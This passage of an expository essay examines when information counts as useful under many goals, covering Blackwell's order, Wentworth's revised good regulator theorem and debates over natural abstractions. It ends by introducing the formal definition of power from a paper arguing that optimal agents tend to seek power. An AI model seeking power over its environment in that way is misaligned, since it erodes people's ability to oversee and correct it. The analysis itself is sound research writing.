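Flint decided the paper had helped him only a little. He still could not tell whether his robot vacuum cleaner was coming to understand human psychology or merely recording data.

### A bet that makes any information useful

The commenter's main objection is that if every utility function counts, any piece of information is useful under some utility function. Usefulness in decisions therefore can't separate relevant from irrelevant information, at least as people normally use those words. This objection doesn't depend on the paradox, and none of the other nine comments on the review addresses it.

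A simple bet proves the point. Suppose that one reading r of a signal raises the probability of some event from p to q. Offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, at the price c = (p + q)/2, halfway between the two probabilities. Without the signal, she would lose c − p = (q − p)/2 on average by buying, so she declines and gets 0. After seeing r, she gains q − c = (q − p)/2 on average by buying. She can decline after every other reading, so

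value of the signal ≥ P(r) · (q − p)/2

The value may be higher, because other readings might also make the ticket worth buying. A reading that lowers the probability of an event raises the probability that the event won't happen, and the ticket can pay out on that instead.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella glimpses a paint tin in her neighbour's garage. This clue is equally likely to raise the probability that his fence is red from 0.5 to 0.6 or to lower it to 0.4. If she can buy a ticket on red for 0.55, the clue is worth 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the ticket costs 0.5, the clue is worth 0.05, though she would then break even on average by buying without the clue.

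The proof works even if nobody sells such tickets, because the ticket only describes a utility function with two actions. Buying has a utility of 0.45 if the fence is red and −0.55 if it is blue, and declining has a utility of 0. We can't exclude the colour by ignoring low-value signals either, because the stakes are arbitrary. If the price and the prize are both a thousand times higher, the same clue is worth 25.

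The proof fails only for signals whose readings never change the probability of any state, which are the signals that have zero mutual information with the state. A signal is therefore useful for some goal exactly when it carries more than zero bits about the state. Flint's orbiting rock counts as useful if its marks shift the probability of anything in human affairs, even slightly.

### Some goals, every goal and most goals

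Requiring a signal to be useful for every goal would exclude far too much. Knowing the weather is useless to someone who bets only on the colour of the fence. Even a signal that reveals everything is useless to a person who would do the same thing in every state.

The demand still fails if we leave out such people, who have no use for any information. A signal then meets the demand if and only if every state has some chance of producing a reading that proves it. Anyone who would benefit from knowing the state would, without a signal, choose an action that is wrong in at least one state, so a reading that proves that state lets her do better. But if no reading proves a certain state, its probability never rises above some number below 1. The signal is then worthless to someone who can buy a ticket that pays 1 in that state, at a price between that number and 1.

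This gives strange results for the fence. A device that reveals both the weather and the colour one day in a thousand, and is otherwise blank, is useful to everyone who has a use for information. A window that shows the weather every day is not useful to all of them, because some only need to know the colour.

Blackwell's order uses "every goal" differently, to compare two signals that may both be worthless for some goals. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a single signal is relevant.

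"Useful for most goals" looks closer to what Flint wanted, because a few odd bets would no longer matter, but whether information qualifies depends on how much weight each goal gets. For example, the clue from the paint tin moves the probability that the fence is red to 0.4 or 0.6, so it is useful for deciding whether to buy a ticket on a red fence at any price between those two. If all prices from 0 to 1 count equally, the clue is useful for a fifth of these tickets, but if only prices from 0.45 to 0.55 count, it is useful for all of them.

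### What a repair would have to do

The commenter suggested narrowing the set of utility functions, limiting computation, or trying something else of that kind.

A narrower set of goals would have to leave out those that make the fence's colour useful, including bets on parity, for which the colour is useful to anyone who already knows the weather. Leaving out complicated or contrived goals won't achieve this. In the fence example, rain and red are equally likely and independent, so swapping the words "rain" and "red" turns the umbrella problem into a bet on the colour. A rule based only on the probabilities and utilities therefore couldn't admit one and reject the other. The rule would have to use some further fact about weather and fences, and that fact can't simply be that people care about the weather, because then we would be choosing the goal again.

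A narrower set of goals could also exclude those of someone who matters. If we admitted only goals about the virus, the doctor's two tests would tie and the paradox would disappear, but the definition would then give her no basis for choosing between them.

Limits on computation would have to include the work of turning a signal into a decision. Including that work could help rank the ship's map above the recorder, but it wouldn't make the colour of the fence irrelevant, because acting on the colour takes almost no computation.

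The limit on memory that Flint had in mind doesn't by itself lead agents with different goals to keep the same information, as it would have to. If the woman can remember only one of two messages, she should keep the weather for the umbrella problem, but someone who earns 1 for naming the colour should keep the colour, and someone who earns 1 for naming the parity should keep that. The same construction works for any partition. If an agent has just enough messages to name the partition's groups, and earns 1 for naming the group that contains the true state, she can be sure of earning 1 only if she keeps that partition.

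The commenter would have made these repairs to ordinary mutual information and left utility out. This works well for the doctor. If we consider only infected patients and count bits about which infection they have, the merged test scores higher, as it does by her own utility. The approach doesn't work for the weather signals A and B, because B carries more bits about the weather but is worse for plain guessing.

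## Wentworth's regulator theorem: what to store before the goal is known

An agent with room for only a few messages can't decide what to remember without some idea of its goal. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considered an agent that has as much room as it needs but wants to waste none of it, and that learns its goal only after choosing what to store. He showed that this agent should store only the posterior its observation gives it about the part of the world that its possible goals concern. His result revises a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

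### The theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as an airport's control tower responds to the traffic around the airport. The event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes is not successful, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. A successful regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same, which is pointless. The simplest successful regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, which Conant and Ashby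 called being a model of the system.

Wentworth finds this notion of a model much too weak. The proof gives the regulator complete knowledge of the system, so a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model. So does one that responds to every event in the same way, if that happens to keep the outcome constant. Neither has to infer anything from incomplete evidence. The title also overstates the result, because Conant and Ashby accept that some successful regulators are not models and call them "unnecessarily complex". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which treats the world and the regulator as computing machines, mentions similar criticisms.

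Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a predictable outcome can be a bad one. For example, a woman who stands under a garden hose in all weathers always gets wet, so the outcome has zero entropy.

Wentworth's first fix was to give the regulator only partial evidence about the system and have it maximize expected utility. If two observations give the same posterior, the same actions are optimal after either one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as if it had computed the posterior and then discarded the observation. But it need not contain anything like a posterior, since a table listing an action for each observation would produce the same behaviour. Wentworth then gave the regulator a memory in order to draw a conclusion about its internal structure.

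### Two stages and a memory

In the revised set-up, S stands for the system, the part of the world that the games are about. The agent first sees an observation X, stores a summary M and loses access to X. It then learns Y, which identifies the game it is playing but carries no information about X or S. Finally, it acts, and its utility depends on the action, the game and S. The agent knows in advance which games are possible and how likely each observation is in each state of S.

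The agent must play every game as well as it could while still observing X. Subject to that, M must contain as little information as possible.

The second stage is essential. If the woman with the umbrella knew her goal from the start, she could look at the sky, decide, and store only "take it" or "leave it". She has to store something more general only because she doesn't yet know what she will have to decide.

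Wentworth also needs the set of possible games to be "sufficiently rich". This means that whenever two observations give different posteriors on S, the best way to play at least one game differs between them. He assumes for simplicity that there is only one best way to play. To allow for ties, we can require that some game has no action that is best under both posteriors. Then, for any two observations x and x′,

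M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

To prove this, suppose first that the posteriors differ. Then in some game, no action is best under both. If x and x′ shared a message, the agent would have the same information in that game after either observation, so it would have to act the same way. It would then play worse than it could have after at least one of them. So an agent that plays optimally must give x and x′ different messages.

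Now suppose the posteriors are the same. In game y, the expected utility of an action a after observation x is

Σₛ P(s | x) · u(a, s, y)

and this has the same value after x′. Whatever is best after one observation is therefore best after the other, in every game. Sharing a message costs the agent nothing, and two messages would preserve a distinction that it never needs. The smallest memory therefore gives them one message, and it has exactly as many messages as there are different posteriors.

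This is one answer to Rischel's question about defining a good model by its usefulness under many utility functions. A summary that is good enough for a rich set of games must preserve every difference in what the observations imply about the system.

### Three skies and two tickets

Suppose the woman looks at the sky in the morning. It is equally likely to be dark, grey or clear, and the probability of rain is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2 respectively. Later, somebody offers to sell her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Her average gain from buying is the probability of rain minus the price.

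| Sky | Probability of rain | Gain from a ticket at 0.5 | Gain from a ticket at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Clear | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.55 |

If the price is always 0.5, she should buy after a dark or grey sky and decline after a clear one. Two messages are enough, because she never needs to tell dark from grey. If the price might also be 0.75, she needs three messages. At 0.75 she should buy only after a dark sky, so she has to tell dark from grey, and she still has to tell grey from clear when the price is 0.5.

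If the two prices are equally likely, she gains about 0.108 on average with three messages and at most about 0.092 with two. To get 0.092, she uses one message for dark and the other for both grey and clear. No further game about the weather could require a fourth message, since there are only three posteriors.

Because of ties, the condition must require that no action is best under both posteriors. If the only ticket costs exactly 0.6, she should buy after a dark sky and decline after a clear one, and after a grey sky either choice is equally good. Her sets of best choices after dark and grey differ, but both include buying, so the two can share a message. Grey could equally well share one with clear.

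### The fence again

Now suppose she also sees the neighbour's fence, which is equally likely to be red or blue regardless of the sky and the weather. There are now six possible observations. How many messages she needs depends on what we choose as S.

| Chosen system S | Different posteriors | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 3 | 3 |
| Colour of the fence | 2 | 2 |
| Weather and colour | 6 | 6 |
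| Parity | 6 | 6 |

If S is the weather, a dark sky with a red fence and a dark sky with a blue fence both give rain a probability of 0.9, so the smallest memory merges them. Blackwell's order could not provide this result. The memory discards the colour of the fence but still serves every goal that concerns only the weather.

But what the agent should store depends mostly on the choice of S. If we choose the colour instead, then by the same theorem the agent should remember the fence and forget the sky. The theorem applies equally well to either choice, so it is as useful to the paint buyer as to the woman with the umbrella. To choose S, we need to know what her goal could be about, though not exactly what it is.

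The parity row shows that a simple system can require a detailed memory. Parity has only two values, yet each of the six observations gives a different posterior on it. The probability of "rain and red or dry and blue" is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2 with a red fence, depending on the sky, and 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 with a blue one. Someone who will be asked only about parity therefore has to remember both the sky and the color of the fence.

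The weather memory leaves out the colour because it provides no evidence about the weather, not because it is trivial. If the neighbour painted his fence red only during dry spells, the colour would change the probability of rain and she would have to keep it.

The theorem also partly addresses the problem of Flint's recorder. Suppose S is a coastline and X is footage of it. The smallest memory leaves out the waves and gulls unless they carry information about the coast, so an agent that stores all the footage keeps more than it needs. This gives the agent a reason to turn the footage into something like a map before it knows its goal, although the recording is still at least as valuable as the map.

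### How much the games assume

The rich-games condition is very close to half of the conclusion. It requires every difference between posteriors to matter in some game, and the theorem concludes that the memory must keep every such difference. The other half, that the memory keeps nothing else, follows without the condition.

The condition is also easy to satisfy if we admit every game about S, because a suitably priced ticket can separate any two different posteriors. *Natural Abstraction* notes that a set of games is rich exactly when it is equivalent, for the given system, to the set of all games. The objection that any information is useful to someone therefore still applies within S. The theorem lets the agent ignore the fence, but the agent must still keep even the smallest facts about the weather.

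Suppose two shades of grey give rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6001. If a ticket might cost 0.60005, an optimal agent has to remember which shade she saw. Yet if the shades are equally likely, merging them costs her at most 0.000025 per ticket, averaged over the times she sees either one. With a real camera, almost every picture would give a slightly different posterior, so the smallest memory that allows optimal choices could be almost as detailed as the footage.

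A set of games can also be rich without representing a wide range of goals. For example, it could contain a single game in which the woman announces a probability of rain and is penalized by the square of her error, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Her best announcement is always her actual probability, so this game separates all three skies. But two messages would be enough for a thousand people with different goals if those goals all depended only on whether rain is more likely than not. The condition measures how finely the games divide the posteriors, which is a poor measure of how much the goals differ.

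*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the requirement that agents play perfectly. Its agents make two-way bets on what will happen if they take certain actions, and Nayebi measures how far their chance of success falls below the best possible, averaged over the bets. If the better side of a bet wins 75% of the time, an agent whose chance of success is 1% below the best possible picks the wrong side at most 1.5% of the time. If the better side wins only 51% of the time, an agent with the same shortfall can pick the wrong side about a quarter of the time.

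To perform well on average, an agent must therefore keep the distinctions that clearly matter in the bets, but it can blur those that hardly matter. This removes the difficulty with the two shades of grey. The results still depend on which bets the agent faces, and Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never depend on.

Wentworth's theorem assumes optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a penalty for storing it, and later information that can select many different games. A commenter on his post took the theorem to imply that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments. Such a network might roughly meet the theorem's conditions, but someone would have to show that its training rewards both good play and a small memory, and that its tasks depend on the features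 in question.

### Memories that are too small

Suppose again that the tickets cost 0.5 or 0.75, but the woman has room for only two messages about the sky. If the lower price comes up more than 60% of the time, she should use one message for both dark and grey. If it comes up less often, she should use one message for both grey and clear.

She can rule out merging dark with clear and keeping grey separate before she knows which games about the weather she'll play. Merging dark with grey is at least as good, because she could use that memory to imitate the other one. She would treat the message "clear" as "grey" three times in eleven, and the message "dark or grey" as "grey" four times in eleven. This imitated "grey" would come up a third of the time and give rain a probability of 0.6, exactly as a real grey sky would. It would be a poor guide to the colour of the sky, but just as useful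 in any game that depends only on the weather.

*Natural Abstraction* turns this kind of comparison into a version of the Blackwell order relative to S. One memory ranks above another exactly when some rule for processing its messages reproduces the probabilities of the other memory's messages in every state of S. As in Blackwell's theorem, this is equivalent to the first memory being at least as valuable in every decision problem, but here the problems are limited to those whose utility depends only on the action and S.

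This order ranks more pairs of memories than Blackwell's does. If the states are the three skies, no two-message memory ranks above another, because each is a different partition with the same number of groups. But relative to the weather, the memory that merges dark with clear ranks below the other two.

Wentworth's theorem identifies the memories at the top of this order. A memory with a different message for each posterior ranks at least as high as every other memory, because it allows the best possible action in every game about S. A memory with fewer messages has to assign the same message to two different posteriors, so it does worse in some game.

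Below that size, people with different goals cannot all agree on one best memory. Suppose there are ten equally likely skies, each with a different probability of rain, and room for five messages. There are 42,525 ways to sort the skies into five groups. The order relative to the weather rules out all but the 126 that come from lining up the skies by their probability of rain and cutting the line in four places. Each of these 126 is the best choice for some goal. *Natural Abstraction* shows that agents can agree on smaller memories if their goals concern only the outcomes of their actions and different actions can lead to the same outcome.

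### The message is only a label

Wentworth writes that M has to store exactly the posterior, though in any encoding. *Natural Abstraction* argues that this overstates what M has to store. In the example, M could be 1, 2 or 3. The agent can use that number to identify which posterior it has, but the numbers do not contain the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

Suppose that in another town, the probability of rain is 0.8 under dark skies, 0.5 under grey skies and 0.1 under clear skies. The smallest memory there also has one message for each sky. An engineer who examined the memories of one agent from each town could not tell which agent came from which town, even if she knew which sky had produced each message.

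The difference appears in how the agents use their messages. If a ticket costs 0.85, the agent from the first town buys it after a dark sky and the agent from the second town doesn't. M and the policy therefore contain the posterior jointly. The policy is the rule that turns a message and a game into an action. The agent doesn't have to work out the probabilities from its observation, since somebody could have built them into the policy beforehand.

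Two systems with the same smallest memory can also differ in what the agent should do when it has less room than that memory needs. In a third town, grey skies might give a probability of 0.2 and clear skies 0.6. The smallest memory is still one message per sky, but merging dark with grey is now the choice that is bad for everyone.

If the theorem is a guide, looking at what Flint's robot vacuum cleaner has stored about its owners is not enough to tell whether it understands them. Flint would also have to examine the rule that uses this information, or find out how the machine would act on it in many different games. Other theorems address how far such behaviour reveals a model of the world.

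### Regulators without a memory limit

Wentworth was not sure whether his first repair, the one without a memory, would also work for a regulator that minimizes entropy. An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose the best action for each observation separately, but an agent that minimizes entropy can't. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and each always leads to a different outcome. Someone who knows the observation can predict the outcome with certainty, but someone who doesn't faces one bit of uncertainty. The best response to one observation may therefore depend on the response to the other.

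*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) shows that the result still holds when the regulator sees only partial evidence about the system and chance can also affect the outcome. Suppose that after some observation the regulator chooses at random between two actions. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. If those two distributions differ, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator could do better by settling on a single action. The same argument works for two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator responds to them differently and this affects the outcomes, it could lower the entropy by giving both the same response. If the difference has no effect on the outcomes, it is unnecessary complexity.

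The simplest entropy-minimizing regulator acts as a function of the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* presents this as a fact about the regulator's behaviour, which doesn't determine how it works inside. In some cases the best regulator does the same thing after every observation. A commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates the temperature without modelling or learning anything, and that minimizing entropy doesn't specify which temperature to aim for. According to the reply, the theorem is a toy model with little use for building thermostats, but reducing the spread of outcomes is often a necessary part of reaching a goal.

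Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, approach such examples differently. They start with an agent, its environment, and a set of good combinations of their states. The agent is a good regulator if this set has a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This definition doesn't involve minimizing entropy or require the agent to be simple.

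They show that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the collection. Because the agent and environment never leave the collection, these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each new sensor reading, they include every possibility the reading leaves open, though they may lose some detail.

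Suppose, for example, that a thermostat has two internal states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step in the "on" state and cools by one degree per step in the "off" state. After each step, the thermostat switches to "on" if it reads 20 degrees or less and to "off" if it reads 21 or more. If it starts "on" at 19 or 20 degrees, or "off" at 21 or 22, the room will stay between 19 and 22. An observer can therefore say that when the thermostat is "on", it believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is "off", it believes the room is at 21 or 22.

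Wentworth's theorem states which distinctions the agent's memory must preserve to play a rich set of games optimally, given a chosen S. Virgo and colleagues make a different claim that needs only one goal, but the beliefs they attribute to the agent depend partly on the observer. The observer chooses where the agent ends, what counts as good and which collection of states to use, so another observer could describe the same machine differently.

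Virgo and colleagues' theorem also allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must attribute the same belief to it whatever happens, such as that the door is open and will stay open. The environment in that model can include any detail the observer likes, even the colour of the neighbour's fence. In Wentworth's terms, the doorstop stores one message, and it would fail as soon as two observations with different posteriors required different actions. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's "model" may not be worth taking seriously, and they leave open how to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation.

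## Goals that concern only what actions can bring about

Under Wentworth's theorem, the woman can forget the fence only if her goals are first restricted to the weather. *Natural Abstraction*, which paulom posted on the AI Alignment Forum in October 2023, also considers a different restriction. This restriction allows any utility function that depends only on the outcome, which is what results from taking an action in a state. All the agents share one world, so the same action in the same state gives each of them the same chance of each outcome.

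In Blackwell's theorem, an agent may get a utility of 1 for saying "red" when the fence is red, even if saying it changes nothing. If utility depends only on outcomes, she can have this goal only if the outcome includes what she said and whether it was true. Otherwise, two combinations of state and action could lead to the same outcome, and every agent would have to value them equally.

### Attainable outcomes

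Suppose an agent has a signal and a plan for using it. These fix her behaviour d(a | ω), the chance that she takes action a in state ω, and the world then fixes how likely each outcome w is:

q(w) = Σ_ω P(ω) · Σₐ d(a | ω) · P(w | ω, a)

Each plan gives one such list of probabilities. A signal's attainable outcomes are all the lists she can produce with that signal.

Two of the three conditions in Blackwell's theorem remain equivalent. Signal S is at least as valuable as signal T for every utility function over outcomes exactly when everything attainable with T is also attainable with S. The earlier proof still works because expected utility is now Σ q(w) · u(w). The separating surface has one coefficient for each outcome, instead of one for each action in each state, so its coefficients define a utility function over outcomes.

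When goals concern only what actions can bring about, a garbling of a signal still can't be better than the original. But one signal can be better than another for every such goal even when the second is not a garbling of the first, because two states can lead to the same outcomes under some actions and different outcomes under others. paulom doesn't know of a simple condition on the signals themselves that would replace garbling.

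### Dry or wet

Suppose the woman can walk along the street or through a greenhouse whose sprinklers run only when it is dry outside. When it rains, she gets wet in the street and stays dry in the greenhouse. In dry weather it is the other way round. The only outcomes are "dry" and "wet".

Without a signal, she stays dry half the time whichever way she goes. The colour of the fence is independent of the weather, so with the colour signal she still stays dry half the time. With the weather signal, she can make her chance of staying dry anything from 0 to 1. Weather therefore ranks above colour for every utility function over these outcomes, although colour is not a garbling of weather. Colour is useless to all these agents, including anyone who would rather get wet. The paint buyer no longer counts, because neither outcome involves anything he wants.

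This filter can also remove too much. In the original umbrella problem, the woman could stay dry by always taking her umbrella, so if "dry" and "wet" were the only outcomes, even knowing the weather would be useless to everybody. It was useful in that problem because she lost a point for carrying the umbrella on a day without rain, and that penalty can count only if the outcome includes whether she carried it.

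If the outcome in the greenhouse example also includes the colour of the fence, there are four possible outcomes, because she can be dry or wet beside a red or a blue fence. One utility function gives 1 to being dry beside a red fence or wet beside a blue one, and 0 to the other two. The table compares the best expected utility for this goal with the best for someone who only wants to stay dry.

| Signal | Wants to be dry | Wants to be dry beside red, soaked beside blue |
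|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weather | 1 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

For the odd goal, parity is as useful as the weather is for the ordinary one. Colour alone is still worth nothing, but it is worth 0.5 to someone who already knows the weather. If the chance of rain were 30%, colour would also be valuable by itself. If she took the street when the fence was red and the greenhouse when it was blue, she would get what she wants 70% of the time instead of 50%.

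Limiting outcomes to what the woman can change doesn't rule out outcomes that depend on the fence. She can't repaint it, but she can change whether her dryness matches it in this way. Suppose the only two outcomes are "match" and "mismatch". Knowing the parity then gives her complete control over the outcome, while knowing the weather gives her none. The definition doesn't favour "dry" and "wet" over "match" and "mismatch", so whoever writes the list of outcomes decides whether the fence is relevant.

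Choosing the list of outcomes is still a smaller decision than choosing a goal, because people who disagree about which outcomes are good can use the same list. How much the resulting order differs from Blackwell's depends on how much the list leaves out. If each outcome includes the whole state and the action, the result is Blackwell's order. If each outcome includes the action and only the state of one chosen system, the result is the order relative to that system.

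### One more message changes everything

*Natural Abstraction* uses shared outcomes to study when agents with too little memory to store everything would all keep the same information. We can picture its main example as a row of lockers. Each locker has one of four colours and one of five numbers, and all twenty combinations are equally likely. An agent sees a locker, stores one message, then goes to another room to choose a key and one of ten prizes. A key for the right number always opens the locker, and a key for the right colour opens it 99% of the time. If the locker opens, she gets the prize she chose, and nothing otherwise.

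With four messages, she can either name the colour and succeed 99% of the time, or name the number, leaving one number out, and succeed 80% of the time. If she names the colour, she can attain any mixture of prizes and nothing in which she gets nothing at least 1% of the time, whereas if she names the number, she must get nothing at least 20% of the time. She can therefore attain every mixture with the colours that she can with the numbers, so nobody prefers the numbers, whichever prizes they like. Someone who would rather have nothing is indifferent, since she can always pick a key that doesn't fit.

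With five messages, she can name the number and succeed every time. Keeping the four colours and using the fifth message for one of the numbers would raise her success rate only from 99% to 99.2%. For every goal, therefore, the best summary is the colours at four messages and the numbers at five. The two summaries share no information, because knowing a locker's colour doesn't help predict its number, so an agent who gains room for one more message should discard everything she used to keep. paulom notes that similar examples can produce a chain of unrelated best summaries of any length.

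This agreement also depends on which lockers are common. The original probabilities didn't matter to Blackwell's order because utilities could be rescaled to offset them. That no longer works, because a prize has to be worth the same whichever locker it came from. Suppose one of the five numbers appears on only one locker in 200. Four messages can then identify the right number 99.5% of the time, so the numbers are more useful than the colours even with four messages. Two agents in the same world who want the same prize can therefore disagree about what to remember because they expect different lockers.

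A bigger memory might matter less if agents can reason about a summary without storing it. In Wentworth's example, which *Natural Abstraction* discusses, people don't need to know the DNA sequence typical of a tree species to understand how it accounts for what the trees have in common. paulom finds this plausible but asks what happens when a concept is so complex that even a label for it doesn't fit in memory.

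### Agreement that vanishes

In another of paulom's examples, the agents agree at one size and disagree at the next. Suppose there are forty lockers, one for each combination of four colours and ten numbers, and the colour keys work as before. Each remaining key fits only one locker and always opens it, but gives only the prize with the same number as that locker.

With four messages, everybody should again remember the colour. Someone who wants prize 3 will use a fifth message to single out one of the four lockers numbered 3, where she is then certain to get it. Her overall chance rises from 99% to 99.025%. Someone who wants prize 7 will single out a locker numbered 7 instead, so no set of five messages is best for both.

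*Natural Abstraction* states that agreement returns at fourteen messages, which seems to be a mistake. The people who want a given prize need to single out four lockers, so the ten prizes together require singling out all forty. With five to thirty-nine messages, somebody has to compromise.

However, little is at stake in this disagreement. The fourth message raises the chance of success by 24.75 percentage points and the fifth by 0.025. If using each message reduces an agent's utility by an amount between those two, measured as a share of the difference in utility between her favourite prize and nothing, every agent who wants a prize will use exactly four messages, and use them for the colours. paulom thinks agents would need to behave roughly like this for shared concepts to be useful in practice, but points out that he designed the world to produce this behaviour. The example doesn't show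 whether real environments resemble these lockers.

### Whether the world supplies the concepts

That question is central to a dispute about what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a short summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones.

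*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. A machine with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, nor will someone who has never come across a laptop have a concept of one. A program with enough memory can list what to do in every situation without forming concepts. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can set these cases aside by requiring similar senses, surroundings and constraints. The post argues that they must also require similar utility functions, which brings the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

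Its main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One system's goal is to make the top half black and the bottom half white. A second system is identical except that its goal is to make the outer rim white and the four-by-four square in the middle black. Both must keep their programs short. According to the post, the first system should develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second should develop "rim" and "middle".

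These two ways of dividing the grid are unrelated, like the lockers' colours and numbers. Each half contains 18 pixels, of which 10 are on the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you predict whether it is on the rim. If each system could keep only one bit about the cursor's position, the bit that gives the first a perfect score would be useless to the second. The systems need different information, even though they share a world and their goals concern only the final board, because the board records every pixel separately, whereas every locker in the first example offers the same prizes.

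A defender of the hypothesis replied that minds need roughly the same environment but not the same senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they found uses for both as they became more capable. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A limited system may use only some of them, while a system with general abilities must be able to use nearly all. An agent could manage without them by simulating the world in full detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. An agent that used a concept that doesn't fit the world would make bad predictions. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use the natural abstractions. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals didn't converge on the same abstractions.

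General ability doesn't by itself single out a few concepts. A player who is ready for any goal about the board must be able to tell all 36 positions apart. That player can then tell the top half from the bottom and the rim from the middle, but can also draw about 34 billion other two-way divisions of the pixels. So the defender's argument depends on some divisions taking much less computation to use than others. *Natural Abstraction* can't settle whether they do, because it doesn't account for the amount of computation required.

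Another commenter imagined both systems playing on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so each would learn the other's categories. This answers the claim that different goals must produce different concepts, but only by making another player's goal part of the environment. *Abstractions are not Natural* had already made a similar point about honeybees. Humans can learn what a bee's dance means, but doing so took years of study by people who wanted to understand it.

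Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, had raised the dependence on goals with Wentworth some months earlier. One response in that discussion was that the world limits which concepts are good. One could define the centre of America as the point with half the population on either side, but few other things depend on where that point is. This suggests preferring facts that influence many other things, which would give less weight to the colour of the fence. Paulom's model can't represent this preference because it lists outcomes without dividing the world into parts that could be near each other or influence each other.

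### Convergent rather than natural

A May 2026 post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, defends a more modest claim by analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes because they all had to move quickly through water. This shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The post suggests that learners likewise arrive at the same concepts when they face similar data and pressures, but may not when those conditions change.

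Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so every mind has a reason to compress what it knows. A full description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but the apple's position and momentum are often enough. According to the post, even aliens would therefore probably share concepts such as arithmetic and solid objects, while more local concepts would probably depend more on the learner.

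Its best evidence for this dependence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier usually agrees with people about which pictures show apples, but a change that people barely notice can make it confidently label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. To fool these classifiers, an attacker has to make changes that people also find meaningful, such as making a cloud look like a mountain by giving it a dark outline and turning its white parts into snow. The standard classifiers had learned concepts that matched human ones on ordinary photographs but differed elsewhere.

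Similarities between AI models are therefore weak evidence about which hypothesis is right. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful models represented their data more similarly than weaker ones did. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports on researchers who questioned what such similarity scores mean and found a more complicated picture. Even if the scores are sound, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* would predict agreement among models trained in similar ways on similar data. Agreement between learners with very different designs, data and goals would be stronger evidence for natural abstractions.

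The post's author cares about the difference mainly because of moral concepts. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, one participant claims that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. If "good" is natural in the strong sense, a capable enough learner should find it in human data. If it is only convergent, a model's version could agree with the human one in every familiar case but differ when someone optimizes hard for it, as happened with the apple and the toaster.

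One commenter doubted that the new hypothesis is really weaker. If convergence requires only that learners share the pressures to predict well and to save resources, almost every learner qualifies, and the two hypotheses predict much the same thing. They differ if convergence also requires similar goals or designs. Even so, the commenter guessed that "good" as humans understand it is not natural.

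Another commenter attributed the difference between natural and convergent concepts to how learners judge similarity. A concept groups similar things together, but two colours can be close in one colour coordinate system and far apart in another. Natural concepts would therefore need a privileged coordinate system, while convergent concepts need only learners who happen to use similar ones.

Someone answered that information theory avoids the choice, using the example of dots that form two bell-shaped clouds. If the picture is smoothly distorted until the clouds are no longer visible, the shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, so the concept survives. But a different smooth distortion could turn a single bell-shaped cloud into the same picture. The answer therefore depends on which description counts as shorter, not only on the probabilities. The fence is a harder case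 because its probabilities give no reason to prefer weather over colour or parity.

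## Averaging over goals, or choosing which goals count

If one signal has to be better than another for every goal, a single strange goal can prevent us from ranking them. A natural fix is to ask which signal is better for most goals, or better on average. Both approaches require someone to decide how much each goal counts, and the answer depends largely on that decision.

### Power as an average over goals

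Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used an average of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to measure power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves step by step between a finite number of positions. A goal, or reward function, assigns a number to each position, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

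Let V(s, R) be the most an agent with goal R can expect to collect in total if it starts at position s. The power of s is then

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

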